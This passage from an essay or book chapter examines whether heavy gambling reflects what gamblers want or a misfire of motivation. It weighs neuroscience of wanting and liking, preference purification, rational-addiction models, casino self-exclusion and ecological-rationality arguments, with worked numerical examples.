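Bernheim and Rangel's less technical account, *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), describes several patterns that are hard to explain if addicts always choose what they want. In 2000, 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely. That year 41 per cent stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7 per cent lasted more than three months. People often relapse after the worst of the withdrawal is over, sometimes after years without the drug.

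Surroundings make a large difference to whether addicts relapse. American soldiers who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War relapsed much less after returning home than other young male addicts did in the same period, plausibly because they met fewer of the cues they associated with the drug. Some addicts also pay to limit their own options, by checking into locked clinics or taking disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink. The consumer in standard economic models would never do this, because extra options can't make her worse off.

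Many addicts call their drug use a mistake, sometimes even while they are using. Bernheim and Rangel quote a description of a man who rushed out to find heroin although he knew it would be disastrous for him. This is strong evidence that he had not simply changed his mind. But not everyone feels such a conflict. The article *Addiction* describes compulsive behaviour in which a person keeps overlooking her longer-term goals without any sense of struggle. Her testimony would then do little to show whether something had gone wrong.

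Other findings support the cold half of the model. Drug users buy less when prices rise, and there is evidence that they cut back in advance when they expect a rise. Most people who try a drug don't become addicted. Even with cocaine, only about 15 or 16 per cent do so within ten years of first use. Cues therefore control behaviour only some of the time.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the 1990s that the brain produces wanting and liking by partly separate processes. They use "wanting" to mean the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on behaviour, and "liking" to mean the pleasure of getting the reward. Rats lick their lips in a characteristic way when they taste sugar. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions would starve if nobody fed them, but Berridge and Robinson found that they still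 licked their lips this way when given sugar, so they seemed to like food without wanting it.

Animals can also want a reward more without enjoying it more. In 2000 Cindy Wyvell and Berridge trained rats to press a lever for sugar and, separately, to associate a cue with sugar. They then injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels, into a part of the brain called the nucleus accumbens. When the cue came on, the rats pressed much harder than usual, even though pressing no longer produced any sugar. The drug did not make them show more signs of pleasure at the taste.

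Berridge and Aldridge (2009), in *Decision Utility, Incentive Salience, and Cue-Triggered “Wanting”*, apply this idea to decisions. A sight, a smell or a vivid thought can trigger a sudden urge to pursue a reward, and the urge can affect a person's decision independently of how much she expects to enjoy the result. *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* likewise describes drug cues that trigger craving even when the person expects or gets less pleasure than before. Such an urge resembles Bernheim and Rangel's hot state, except that it varies in strength and a person can sometimes resist it.

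Bernheim and Rangel also suggest why such a process exists. Many animals have a fast system that learns which actions lead to rewards in which circumstances. It can learn only about near-term results, but slow reasoning has drawbacks too, and they think evolution produced a compromise between the two. Normally the system corrects itself, because a disappointing meal lowers the forecast for the next one. An addictive drug acts directly on the system as well as through the experience it gives, so the forecast can stay high after the pleasure has declined.

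This is a misfire in the sense defined earlier, but it is less clear that a slot machine causes the same one. A slot machine puts nothing into the player's blood. If her fast system works normally, she should learn from several thousand losing spins that pressing the button doesn't pay, unless something else stops her. She might, for example, give little weight to whatever follows bad news, as the starlings seemed to.

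Research on gamblers suggests some overlap with drug addiction. *When cues take the wheel* reviews experiments on alcohol use, binge eating, gambling and internet gaming disorders. Cues commonly trigger responses in all four disorders, but they do so through several partly overlapping processes that differ between subgroups of patients. One gambler may feel a strong urge to play when she sees a gambling machine, while another may mainly find it hard to look away.

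Habit is another possibility. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* explains that people perform goal-directed actions because they value the expected result, but their surroundings can trigger a habit whether or not they still want the result. An experimenter could test for this by making a player's winnings worthless and seeing whether she keeps playing. If she stops at once, she was playing for the winnings. If she continues, she may be acting from habit, but she may also enjoy the game, so the test would need a separate measure of enjoyment.

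### Gambling that begins with a medicine

The most direct evidence that a change in the brain can make people start gambling comes from treatment for Parkinson's disease. The disease kills cells that produce dopamine, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors. Some patients with no history of gambling problems began to gamble heavily while taking these drugs.

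In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a survey of 3,090 patients treated at 46 centres in the United States and Canada. They looked for problem gambling, compulsive buying, compulsive sexual behaviour and binge eating. Of the patients taking an agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one of these problems, compared with 6.9 per cent of those not taking one. Across the whole sample, 5.0 per cent had a gambling problem.

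The survey assessed each patient only once and did not assign the drugs at random, so by itself it can't show that the drugs caused the gambling. But clinical reports describe patients who started gambling after going on an agonist and often stopped after their doctors reduced the dose or withdrew the drug. Most of these reports cover few patients and have no comparison group, but the timing makes coincidence unlikely.

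The medicine did not give these patients false beliefs about the odds or any reason to care less about their savings, so their case shows that heavy gambling can start with a change in motivation alone. It doesn't show that the changed motivation was an error. Perhaps the drug gave some patients a real love of gambling while they took it, and stopping the drug would end that love as surely as it would end an unwelcome urge. To tell the two apart, we would want to know whether the patients enjoyed gambling at the time and whether they approved of their wish to do it, though how much such approval should count is a question for later.

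It is also hard to generalize from these patients to ordinary gamblers. More than four fifths of the patients on agonists had none of the four problems, so the drug alone is not enough to cause them. It also leads some people to shop or eat compulsively, so its effect is not specific to gambling. It seems to make people want rewards in general more strongly, and nothing suggests that it makes anyone expect streaks. The Parkinson's evidence makes it more plausible that some people in casinos want to play without liking or valuing it, but it doesn't show how many.

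### Purifying preferences

If some choices are errors, an economist might try to correct for them through *preference purification*, which means reconstructing what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning and using the result to measure her welfare. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, for example, ask what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control.

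*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes several ways to infer what people would choose if they made no errors. In one, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin work out a person's beliefs from her bets. Suppose a player bets on whether a machine will repeat its last result or alternate. If she would rather win $10 on a repetition than $10 on an alternation, she is acting as if repetition is more likely. If the machine repeats only 30 per cent of the time, the economist can work out what she would have bet had she known this.

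Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker instead correct for the way people weight probabilities. For the lottery buyer in the previous section, their method would replace the inflated weight she gives to winning with the real probability. If she cared only about the average winnings, her $1 ticket would then be worth 50 cents to her instead of $5, and her purified preference would be to keep her dollar.

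Correcting beliefs works well for the gambler. It requires only that she wants more money and that the machine has a certain pattern, which anyone can check. Infante and colleagues accept a similar case, in which customers facing complicated tariffs pay more than they need to for the same electricity. Correcting beliefs is more doubtful for the lottery buyer. She chooses as if she had a false belief, but she may know that her chance is one in a million and would say so if asked.

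Infante and colleagues make this point with a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Standard expected utility theory rules out holding both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, both choices depend on whether 0.11 × *u*($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × *u*($2,500,000), so a consistent person would take the $500,000 option both times or neither time.

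The statistician Leonard Savage, who had set out the theory's axioms, at first made the inconsistent pair of choices himself. On reflection he changed the second and said he had corrected an error. But changing the first would have satisfied the axioms just as well, because a consistency rule doesn't determine which of two conflicting choices is the mistake.

### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues' main objection is that purification assumes people have a capacity to form consistent preferences that don't depend on irrelevant features of the situation. Removing a person's errors could reveal her true preferences only if she had this capacity, and psychology gives no reason to believe in it. They call it the *inner rational agent* and picture it as trapped in a shell of ordinary human psychology. They accuse economists of reasoning as if this picture were true, though not of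 taking it literally.

They illustrate the objection with Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. Suppose we give Joe Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him, but there is no formula for weighing enjoyment against health. If his reasons don't settle the matter, his choice could still depend on the display without any error in his reasoning.

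The same applies to the woman at the slot machine. With perfect knowledge and self-control, she would stop expecting streaks and could leave whenever she decided to. She would still have to decide whether an evening's excitement is worth $50, and she might decide differently on the casino floor than at home.

Some defenders might identify the inner agent with slow, deliberate thinking and the shell with fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that the fast processes evolved first and that deliberate thinking may mainly assist them, so there is no obvious reason to expect deliberate thinking by itself to produce complete and consistent preferences. Bernheim and Rangel's own evidence supports this, since they report that people with damage to the fast forecasting system have trouble with even fairly simple choices. If so, the cold state in their model can't be reasoning without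 the older system.

But Infante and colleagues accept that models with a hot and a cold state may suit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit, and former users who deliberately avoid cues. A gambler who takes the long way home to avoid a casino seems similar. Infante and colleagues' objection applies mainly to people whose choices vary with the situation for other reasons, probably including many occasional gamblers.

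Bernheim later became more cautious about looking for hidden goals. Bernheim (2008) finds serious conceptual difficulties in recovering them from inconsistent choices, and discusses an alternative he developed with Rangel. This method defines welfare directly by what people choose, but can set aside choices made when something impaired their ability to pay attention or process information. If the remaining choices conflict, it leaves the options unranked. For the gambler, the method might ignore the choices she makes amid the lights and noise. But if her choices at her kitchen table also conflict, it gives no answer. His *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016) further limits the grounds for overruling people's choices, to cases where they misunderstand how their options lead to outcomes. That would include choices the gambler makes because she believes in streaks, but not those she makes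 because she loves excitement.

### Hausman's reply and the rejoinder

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who supports purification in some cases, agrees that there is no inner rational agent but denies that his argument needs one. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks this is enough to show that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets. We can therefore say that Joe would prefer the fruit if he were not making a mistake, without supposing that an inner agent has worked this out. Similarly, if the woman cares about her savings and regrets her evenings at the casino, we could say that she really prefers to keep her money.

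In their rejoinder, "On the Econ within" (2016), Infante and colleagues fill in the story differently. Joe also cares about small pleasures and thinks spontaneity has a place in life. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had brought too little money and had to settle for fruit, he would have regretted that too. Asking him which mood reflects his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is at the time.

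Hausman also suggests finding out what people prefer by offering them choices in an unbiased setting. Infante and colleagues answer that nobody knows which setting that is. For some pairs of options, people tend to favor one when they choose between them and the other when they price each separately, and neither method is obviously biased. Psychologists have found this with gambles in particular, where people often choose the bet with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize.

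The rejoinder succeeds against regret as a test, since a woman who feels bad at breakfast about her losses might have felt bad about missing the fun if she had stayed at home. But some gamblers also stay away from casinos when they are calm, ask the casino to ban them, or give their bank cards to someone else. A critic could answer that this is only one mood overriding another, as the gambling mood does later. The evidence on wanting and habit is more useful here. If the woman would keep pressing when she no longer enjoys the game and couldn't keep her winnings, then her play, unlike Joe's choice of cake, doesn't come from weighing things differently. Hausman's conclusion is then right about her, but more because of how the mechanism works than because of her regrets.

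### A test of coherence

In a later version of purification, a person's purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes were consistent with one another and otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. This version does not assume that a more consistent self exists inside her, or that any process in her brain produces these preferences.

One rule of consistency is that if someone intends to reach a goal, and believes that this requires a certain step and that the step is up to her, she should intend to take it. Suppose the woman intends to save for a deposit on a flat. She believes she must give up gambling to do so and that this is up to her, but she intends to go to the casino tonight. She can become consistent by changing only that last intention.

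But she could also become consistent by giving up on the flat. That also changes one intention, so it isn't clear that either version is closer to who she is now. Defenders can reply that preferences are only evidence of a person's welfare, as Hausman holds, and that other evidence can decide between the two. Most people are better off with savings than without, which favours keeping the plan to buy the flat. That seems reasonable, but it relies on a general truth about people and not on something she values more than gambling. This weakens their claim to judge her by her own standards.

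The test also has a problem with severe gambling, because the rule applies only to steps that the person believes are up to her. Members of Alcoholics Anonymous begin by admitting that they are powerless over alcohol, and a gambler might believe the same about slot machines. If she does, she can intend to save, believe that saving requires her to stop, and have no intention of stopping, all without breaking the rule. Her attitudes may be consistent even though her behaviour defeats her main goal, so we still need something like Bernheim and Rangel's hot state to explain what has gone wrong.

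The coherence test works best for the woman between these extremes, who believes she could stop and has clear plans that gambling interferes with. It also leaves some gamblers' preferences unchanged. If a woman knows the odds, sets aside $50 for the evening and thinks the excitement is worth it, she has no inconsistency to correct, and her purified preference is to go to the casino.

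## The view that gambling shows what gamblers want

Many economists would say that a woman who sets aside $50 for an evening at the casino has preferences that need no correcting, as do most of the people playing beside her. She could have spent the money on dinner, but she chose a slot machine. On this view, players are buying excitement, hope, company or a few hours of absorption, and the average loss is the price, just as concertgoers pay for a ticket. Anyone who calls her play a misfire therefore has to name something it fails to achieve besides making money, the failure critics usually point to.

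The gambling industry likes this argument. David Forman of the American Gaming Association, a lobby group, said of sports betting in 2024: "It is not an investment, it's an entertainment option." Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, quote him sceptically, since they set out to measure bettors' mistakes. But they accept that people can have good reasons to bet, such as making a match more fun to watch, enjoying the planning, and relieving stress. In their model, the price of betting is the expected loss, which averaged 9 cents per dollar for American sports bettors in 2023. A bettor who made no mistakes would stop once betting another dollar brought her less than 9 cents' worth of enjoyment.

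The same reasoning applies to lotteries. Suppose a $2 ticket gives a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million, so it returns $1 on average. The other $1 buys anticipation. If the buyer gets her ticket on Monday for Saturday's draw and spends ten minutes a day imagining what she would do with the money, she gets an hour of daydreaming for $1. A $12 cinema seat for a two-hour film costs $6 an hour. Some buyers may enjoy the daydream only because they overrate their chance of winning, but others know the odds and need only a chance above zero, much as people cry at films they know are fiction.

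### What a choice reveals

*Revealed preference* is the preference an economist infers from someone's choice by assuming that she chose what she ranked highest. If she had $50 to spend on either dinner or the casino and went to the casino, the economist infers that she ranked the casino higher that evening. He doesn't need to know why, and he can't substitute his own tastes for hers. But the method requires some consistency. If she picks the casino when dinner costs the same, she shouldn't pick dinner next time unless something relevant has changed.

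Gamblers seemed to fail this requirement because many of them also buy insurance, so they pay both to take on risk and to get rid of it. *Something for Nothing* (2012), a paper on models of gambling, treats explaining why people do both as a basic test of any theory in the field.

Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed a solution in 1948. For most people an extra dollar matters less the richer they are, which makes them dislike risk. Friedman and Savage suggested that this reverses over some range of wealth, perhaps because a large enough gain would lift a person into a different social class. Someone with wealth *w* will then pay *c* for a chance *p* of a prize *G* if

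*p* × *u*(*w* − *c* + *G*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − *c*) > *u*(*w*),

where *u* is the utility of her wealth. Suppose she has $30,000 and her utility at different levels of wealth is as follows.

| Wealth | Utility |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 40 |
| $29,750 | 99.5 |
| $30,000 | 100 |
| $229,750 | 700 |

An insurer charges her $250 to cover a 1 per cent chance of losing $20,000, which is an average loss of $200. Her utility is 99.5 with the policy, and her expected utility without it is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 40 = 99.4, so she insures. A lottery ticket also costs $250 and gives her a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $200,000, which is worth $200 on average. Her expected utility with the ticket is 0.001 × 700 + 0.999 × 99.5 = 100.1, compared with 100 without it, so she buys it. Each purchase costs her $50 more than it returns on average, but her preferences are consistent.

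This works for life-changing prizes but not for someone who feeds a slot machine a dollar at a time. Over a few dollars the utility curve is practically straight, so an average loss of ten cents a spin should be enough to put her off. Conlisk (1993), in *The Utility of Gambling*, deals with small bets by adding a tiny enjoyment of gambling, *g*, to the utility of an otherwise cautious person. In simplified form, she bets if

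expected utility of the bet + *g* > utility of not betting.

In the table, a dollar is worth about 0.002 units of utility to someone with $30,000, so losing ten cents lowers her utility by 0.0002. If the fun of a spin is worth 0.0003, she plays. The same *g* makes no difference to serious decisions. If winning $20,000 would add 30 units to her utility and losing it would take away 60, a fair coin toss would lower her utility by 15 units on average, and she would refuse it. Conlisk shows that adding *g* can also explain why she plays large lotteries while still buying insurance and spreading her investments.

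### Rational addiction

This account works well for someone who gambles a little every week for fun, but it is harder to apply to someone whose gambling grows until it crowds out other things. The economist Alfred Marshall granted in 1890 that gambling gives pleasure but complained that it tends to produce "a restless, feverish character". If he was right, a night of gambling can harm the gambler beyond the money lost that night.

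Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, build such costs into the person's own calculation. In their model, her utility at any moment is

*u*(*t*) = *u*[*y*(*t*), *c*(*t*), *S*(*t*)],

where *c* is her consumption of the addictive good, *y* is her consumption of everything else, and *S* is a stock left over from past use. The stock grows as she consumes and fades at a rate *δ*, so it changes by *c* − *δS*. For a harmful good, a larger stock lowers her well-being but can also raise the value of consuming more. She foresees all this. The full price she considers is the market price plus the value of the harm that today's use will do later.

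A gambler's tastes, meaning the function *u*, never change, but her stock does. Suppose a woman's evening has these values, after subtracting her gambling losses.

| | Evening at home | Evening at the casino |
|---|---|---|
| She has rarely gambled | 100 | 95 |
| She has gambled for years | 60 | 80 |

Years of gambling have made her evenings worse both at home and out, but more so at home. She used to prefer staying in by 5 and now prefers going out by 20. She is less happy than she was, but keeping her at home tonight would make her even less happy. Becker and Murphy use this point to answer the objection that real addicts are often miserable.

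A woman with foresight could still end up in the second row through impatience, since the model lets people care very little about the future, or through bad luck. If a divorce temporarily lowers the value of an evening at home from 100 to 50, she may gamble through it knowing what will follow. By the time her life has settled down, her stock may be so large that she keeps playing. The model can have a threshold below which people drift back to abstaining and above which they drift towards heavy use, so a temporary shock can have permanent effects.

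The model is compatible with an evolutionary explanation of the tendency to form habits. In *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, Smith and Tasnádi (2005) set out conditions under which forming a habit is biologically optimal, and argue that research on opiates in mammals' brains supports the idea that past use raises the value of present use. So someone could accept that natural selection produced the habit-forming mechanism and still hold that the gambler is using it to get what she wants.

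### Players who are not trying to win

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent fifteen years studying machine gambling in Las Vegas. Her book *Addiction by Design* describes a trance that players call the zone, in which worries, other people and even their own bodies fade from awareness. Its introduction begins with Mollie, a hotel reservations clerk who played video poker. She had spent whole paycheques in two-day sessions and cashed in her life insurance to keep playing. Winning had excited her at first, but she had since learned her chances, and she put any winnings straight back into the machine. She told Schüll that she was "not playing to win" but to stay in the zone.

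Sharon, who had trained as a doctor and worked as a card dealer, said a gambling machine was one of the few places where she felt certain about anything, because she could keep playing whether she won or lost. Randall, an electronics technician, said he could erase himself at the machines. Some players found a jackpot annoying because it interrupted the flow.

Gamblers like Mollie are strong evidence for the view that gambling shows what gamblers want. Putting her winnings back into the game would be foolish if she were trying to make money, but it makes sense if she is buying time to play. Players can finish a game every three or four seconds, or about a thousand an hour. At 25 cents a game, with a house edge of ten per cent, an hour costs $25 on average, so a $250 win buys ten more hours. Casinos sell this playing time and call it "time on device".

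But Mollie also said that as she grew wiser about her chances she became "weaker, less able to stop". After a Gamblers Anonymous meeting, another player asked Schüll how anyone could gamble responsibly on machines that made people behave irresponsibly. Many of these players hated what they were doing. Schüll (2013) also quotes a slot machine designer who said that his company's best customers were not interested in entertainment and wanted to be totally absorbed. He agrees with Mollie that money isn't the goal, but his remark fits badly with Forman's view that people are choosing how to spend their entertainment budget.

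The rational-addiction model can still explain Mollie's gambling. She would belong in the second row of the table, buying relief from evenings that her earlier play had spoiled. Her testimony rules out any explanation that depends on her expecting to win, including one in which she expects a streak to pay. It doesn't show whether she is getting what she wants or is driven by a cue-triggered urge of the kind that Bernheim and Rangel describe.

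The players Schüll interviewed were mostly addicts. At any time about 1 to 2 per cent of people meet the criteria for pathological gambling, and another 3 to 4 per cent have a milder problem. Studies have found, though, that problem gamblers provide 30 to 60 per cent of gambling revenue. Interviews with addicts may therefore be a poor guide to the typical player, but a much better guide to the gambling that produces a large share of the revenue.

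### Whether a taste can explain anything

A critic might say that all this is too easy. If a man burned a dollar bill every morning, we could say that he liked small fires. Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004), in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, state the problem precisely. Suppose someone takes a sure outcome *x* over a gamble *P* whenever

*W*(*x*) ≥ *W*(*P*) − *C*(*x*, *P*),

where *W* is the value of an option apart from any feelings about gambling, and *C* is the cost to her of gambling, which is negative if she enjoys it. If *C* can take any value for any pair of options, the formula fits every possible set of choices, even ones that go round in a circle. The psychologist Amos Tversky complained in 1967 that the approach gave no testable predictions.

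Restricting *C* is the obvious remedy, but it has odd results. Suppose every bet gives a woman 50 cents' worth of fun. She would then prefer a coin toss that pays either $10 or $9.90 to a certain $10, because she values the toss at $9.95 + $0.50 = $10.45. The toss can never pay more than the sure thing and may pay less, so her choice breaks a basic rule of rationality called *stochastic dominance*. Diecidue and colleagues show that almost any utility of gambling leads to a violation of this rule or of transitivity, the rule that forbids circular preferences. I don't think this should trouble a defender much. The woman's choice looks irrational only if we ignore the suspense she gets for an average of five cents, and on this view paying for suspense is all that gamblers do.

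Defenders have a better answer to Tversky, which is that their models predict how people respond to prices. Brown and colleagues estimate that when the average loss on sports betting rises by one cent per dollar, people bet between 10 and 21 per cent less. Their evidence includes an experiment that paid frequent bettors two cents for every dollar they cut from their usual betting. (They also find that these bettors overestimate their returns, so responding to a price doesn't mean seeing it correctly.)

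But Gary Becker himself had argued in 1962 that demand would fall as prices rose even if people didn't choose rationally (Langlois 2009, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*). Suppose a woman has $60 a month for gambling, an evening costs $10, and she picks a number of evenings at random from zero to six. She goes three times a month on average. If the price doubles, she can afford at most three evenings, so her average falls to one and a half even though she still chooses at random.

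A response to future prices is stronger evidence of foresight. If past gambling raises the value of gambling now, someone who expects it to become expensive next year has a reason to cut down before the habit grows, but a person who ignores the future would not do so. Becker and Murphy point to smoking for evidence of foresight. By one estimate, cigarette consumption per person in the 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on the dangers of smoking was 34 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, although the harm lay decades away for many smokers.

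Gruber and Kőszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found that the results of earlier studies on smokers' responses to future prices were very fragile. They then studied tax rises that American states had passed but not yet put into effect, and found strong evidence that smoking fell as soon as people knew a rise was coming. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* reports, however, that younger and less educated smokers behave much more short-sightedly than others.

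These results answer the charge that the theory predicts nothing, but they don't show that addicts make no mistakes. A smoker who hates his habit and expects to give in to it next year also has a reason to cut down when he hears that a tax is coming. The evidence also comes from cigarettes, which have their price on the packet. Slot machine players usually can't see the house edge, so they would find it hard to respond to a change in it, let alone to a future change.

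### Gamblers who ask casinos to keep them out

Many casinos let customers ban themselves, a practice known as *voluntary self-exclusion*. In New Zealand, a person who breaks such a ban may have to leave the premises and pay a fine of NZ$500. Self-exclusion is awkward for the view that choices reveal preferences, because the same person may sign a ban on Monday and try to enter the casino on Friday. These choices seem to reveal opposite preferences.

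Follow-up studies tend to find that people gamble less after they sign up for self-exclusion, though some break their bans. But the evidence is weak. In *Review of Self-exclusion from Gambling Venues as an Intervention for Problem Gambling*, Gainsbury (2013) found very little robust research on whether the programmes work. *A Systematic Review of Land-Based Self-Exclusion Programs* covers 19 studies, all naturalistic, meaning that researchers observed people who had chosen to join rather than assigning anyone to a ban. People probably join when their gambling is at its worst and they are most determined to stop, so some would have cut down anyway.

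A defender can point out that relatively few gamblers ban themselves, and that most of the bettors Brown and colleagues surveyed did not say they were betting too much. Some who do ban themselves may want to satisfy a husband or wife, which is an ordinary preference. For the rest, Becker and Murphy explain failed attempts to quit by comparing drinkers who say they want to stop but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. They argue that both will act when they find a way to make the long-term benefits outweigh the short-term drawbacks, and that a drinker may try several methods before one works. A casino ban could be one of these methods.

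It is hard to explain why a person with a consistent plan would need a ban. Suppose the woman who has gambled for years goes out once a week, and an evening at the casino is worth 80 to her. If she quits, her free evening will be worth 60 for eight weeks and then recover to 100. She loses 20 a week for eight weeks and gains 20 a week afterwards, so she breaks even after sixteen weeks. If she is patient enough to find this worthwhile, she can stop without a ban, and if she isn't, she has no reason to sign one.

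A ban helps her only if it changes something. It might make quitting less painful, for example by ending her nightly wondering about whether to go, or by stopping the casino's offers. If her evenings at home were then worth 70 from the start, quitting might become worthwhile without any change in her preferences. Otherwise, she expects to want something different on Friday, or to act against what she wants, and is using the ban to stop herself.

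These explanations differ on whether a ban that is easy to break would help. If a ban works by sparing the gambler the nightly decision, it could help even when nobody checks her name at the door, but if it works by physically keeping her out, it should do little without enforcement. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people who ask for a ban to stricter or looser enforcement.

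## The view that the rule is sound and the standard is wrong

One group of psychologists judges a rule by how well it works in the surroundings it suits. They suspect that many textbook errors come from testing people in the wrong surroundings or by the wrong standard. They would say there may be nothing wrong with expecting streaks, even if a gambler loses money by doing so.

Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd, who led much of this research, call a heuristic *ecologically rational* "to the degree that it is adapted to the structure of an environment". *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes the study of ecological rationality as finding out in which environments a heuristic succeeds or fails, and why. Their main opponents work in the tradition of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who compared people's answers with the rules of logic and probability and found many systematic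 mistakes.

Cosmides and Tooby, who share Gigerenzer's outlook, compare reasoning to colour vision. A green car looks green at noon and at sunset, despite the change in light, but it looks brown under a sodium street lamp. This doesn't show that people have bad eyesight. Cosmides and Tooby think many laboratory puzzles put reasoning under similarly unusual conditions, so errors on them don't show that people reason badly.

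### Puzzles that mislead

In 1978 researchers asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that comes out positive for 5 per cent of people who don't have it. They had to estimate the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. If the test never misses a case, the answer is about 2 per cent. Only 18 per cent of the group came close, and 45 per cent said 95 per cent.

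Cosmides and Tooby rewrote the problem in whole numbers. One in every 1,000 Americans has the disease, and 50 out of every 1,000 healthy people test positive. People can more or less count the answer, because one sick person tests positive along with about 50 healthy ones, so about 1 in 51 people who test positive is sick. Samuels, Stich and Bishop report in *Ending the Rationality Wars* that 76 per cent of people got this version right.

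Cosmides and Tooby explain the improvement by arguing that our ancestors learned about chances by counting, as when three hunts out of 20 succeed, and never saw a percentage. But Kahneman and Tversky also found that whole numbers help, and they think this is because the wording gives clues about which group contains which. The improvement fits either explanation.

Other supposed errors may come from a misunderstanding. Kahneman and Tversky described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

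Gigerenzer points out that "probable" can also mean plausible. In conversation people don't give a life story unless it matters, and Linda's matters only if the question is about plausibility. Some people may also take the first option to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014), in *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, criticise much of this research programme but accept this kind of defence, because it depends only on what people could reasonably take the question to mean.

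### A simple rule against a richer one

Gigerenzer and his colleagues also claim that simple rules can be more accurate than complicated ones. Their best-known rule is *take-the-best*. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person checks one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, perhaps whether the city has a team in the top football league. If only one city has a team, she picks that city and ignores everything else she knows. If both or neither have one, she moves on to the next clue.

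In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this rule against *multiple regression*, a standard statistical method that gives every clue its own weight. They used 20 data sets on subjects from house prices to homelessness, and fitted each method to half of a set before using it to predict the other half. Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, calls the chapter on this test one of the more interesting in the group's book. The average results were as follows.

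| Method | Clues used per comparison | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fit the old data better than take-the-best did but predicted the new data less well. This is a sign of *overfitting*, which means treating accidents of a small sample as lasting patterns. Regression has to estimate a weight for every clue, and each estimate picks up some of these accidents. Take-the-best needs only a rough order of clues, so it has less to get wrong.

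Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, explain such results by separating two sources of error. For an estimate of a fixed quantity,

expected squared error = bias² + variance,

where bias is how far off the estimate is on average, and variance is how much it jumps about from one sample to the next.

Suppose a baker opens a new shop that will sell an average of 54 loaves a day, though she doesn't know it. She could assume that it will sell 50, like her other shops. That guess is 4 too low and never varies, so its squared error is 16. Or she could average the new shop's sales over the first few days. This has no bias, but if daily sales have a standard deviation of 12, the expected squared error is 144 divided by the number of days. After four days that is 36, which is worse than the guess. The two methods are equal after nine days, and the average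 is better from then on.

An inherited expectation of clumps may work like the baker's guess. A forager who has looked at four trees knows very little about how the fruit is distributed, and would often do better to assume clumps than to trust her sample. But this argument weakens as evidence accumulates. After a few evenings at a slot machine, a player has seen so many results that a small sample can't explain her belief in streaks.

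### A good default in the wrong place

Defenders of the streak expectation say it is a good default because food and much else come in clumps. A casino is one of the few places where each outcome is independent of the last. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar case for the opposite expectation, the gambler's fallacy, writing that "in any world without casinos, the gambler's fallacy is rarely a fallacy". After five days of rain, an early human had reason to expect sun, since spells of weather end. Casino owners pay for smooth, symmetrical roulette wheels so that nobody can find such a pattern.

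Expecting a streak can be sensible even in a game of chance if the game might not be fair. Suppose a man at a fairground throws double six three times running. An onlooker thought beforehand that there was one chance in a thousand that his dice always land this way. Fair dice do it once in 46,656 tries (36 × 36 × 36). The chance that the dice are loaded is now

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999/46,656) ≈ 0.98,

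so the onlooker should expect another double six. In a properly run casino, she would have much better reason to think the dice were fair.

The same argument supports two opposite expectations, which is a little too convenient. A forager may need one for the forest and the other for the single bush, but she also has to know which situation she is in. The argument would be more convincing with an explanation of why a gambler treats one game like the forest and another like the bush.

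Critics may also be wrong to judge every bet by its average return. Cosmides and Tooby describe a bird choosing between two patches that both yield about 200 seeds a day. One is steady, and the other gives anything from 50 to 400. If the bird needs 100 seeds to survive the night, it should take the steady patch. If it needs 300, it should take the variable one, because on the steady patch it will almost certainly starve. Cosmides and Tooby report that people choose the same way when experimenters tell them how much they need.

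Now suppose a woman has $50 and will lose her home unless she has $100 by morning. She can make an even-money bet with a 45 per cent chance of winning. Staking the whole $50 loses her $5 on average, but it gives her a 45 per cent chance of keeping her home. If she stakes a dollar at a time instead, until she has either $100 or nothing, her chance of success is

1 / [1 + (0.55/0.45)⁵⁰],

or about 1 in 23,000. Small stakes are less hopeless in a game with bigger and rarer prizes. Still, a pressing need explains one desperate bet better than it explains an evening of dollar spins.

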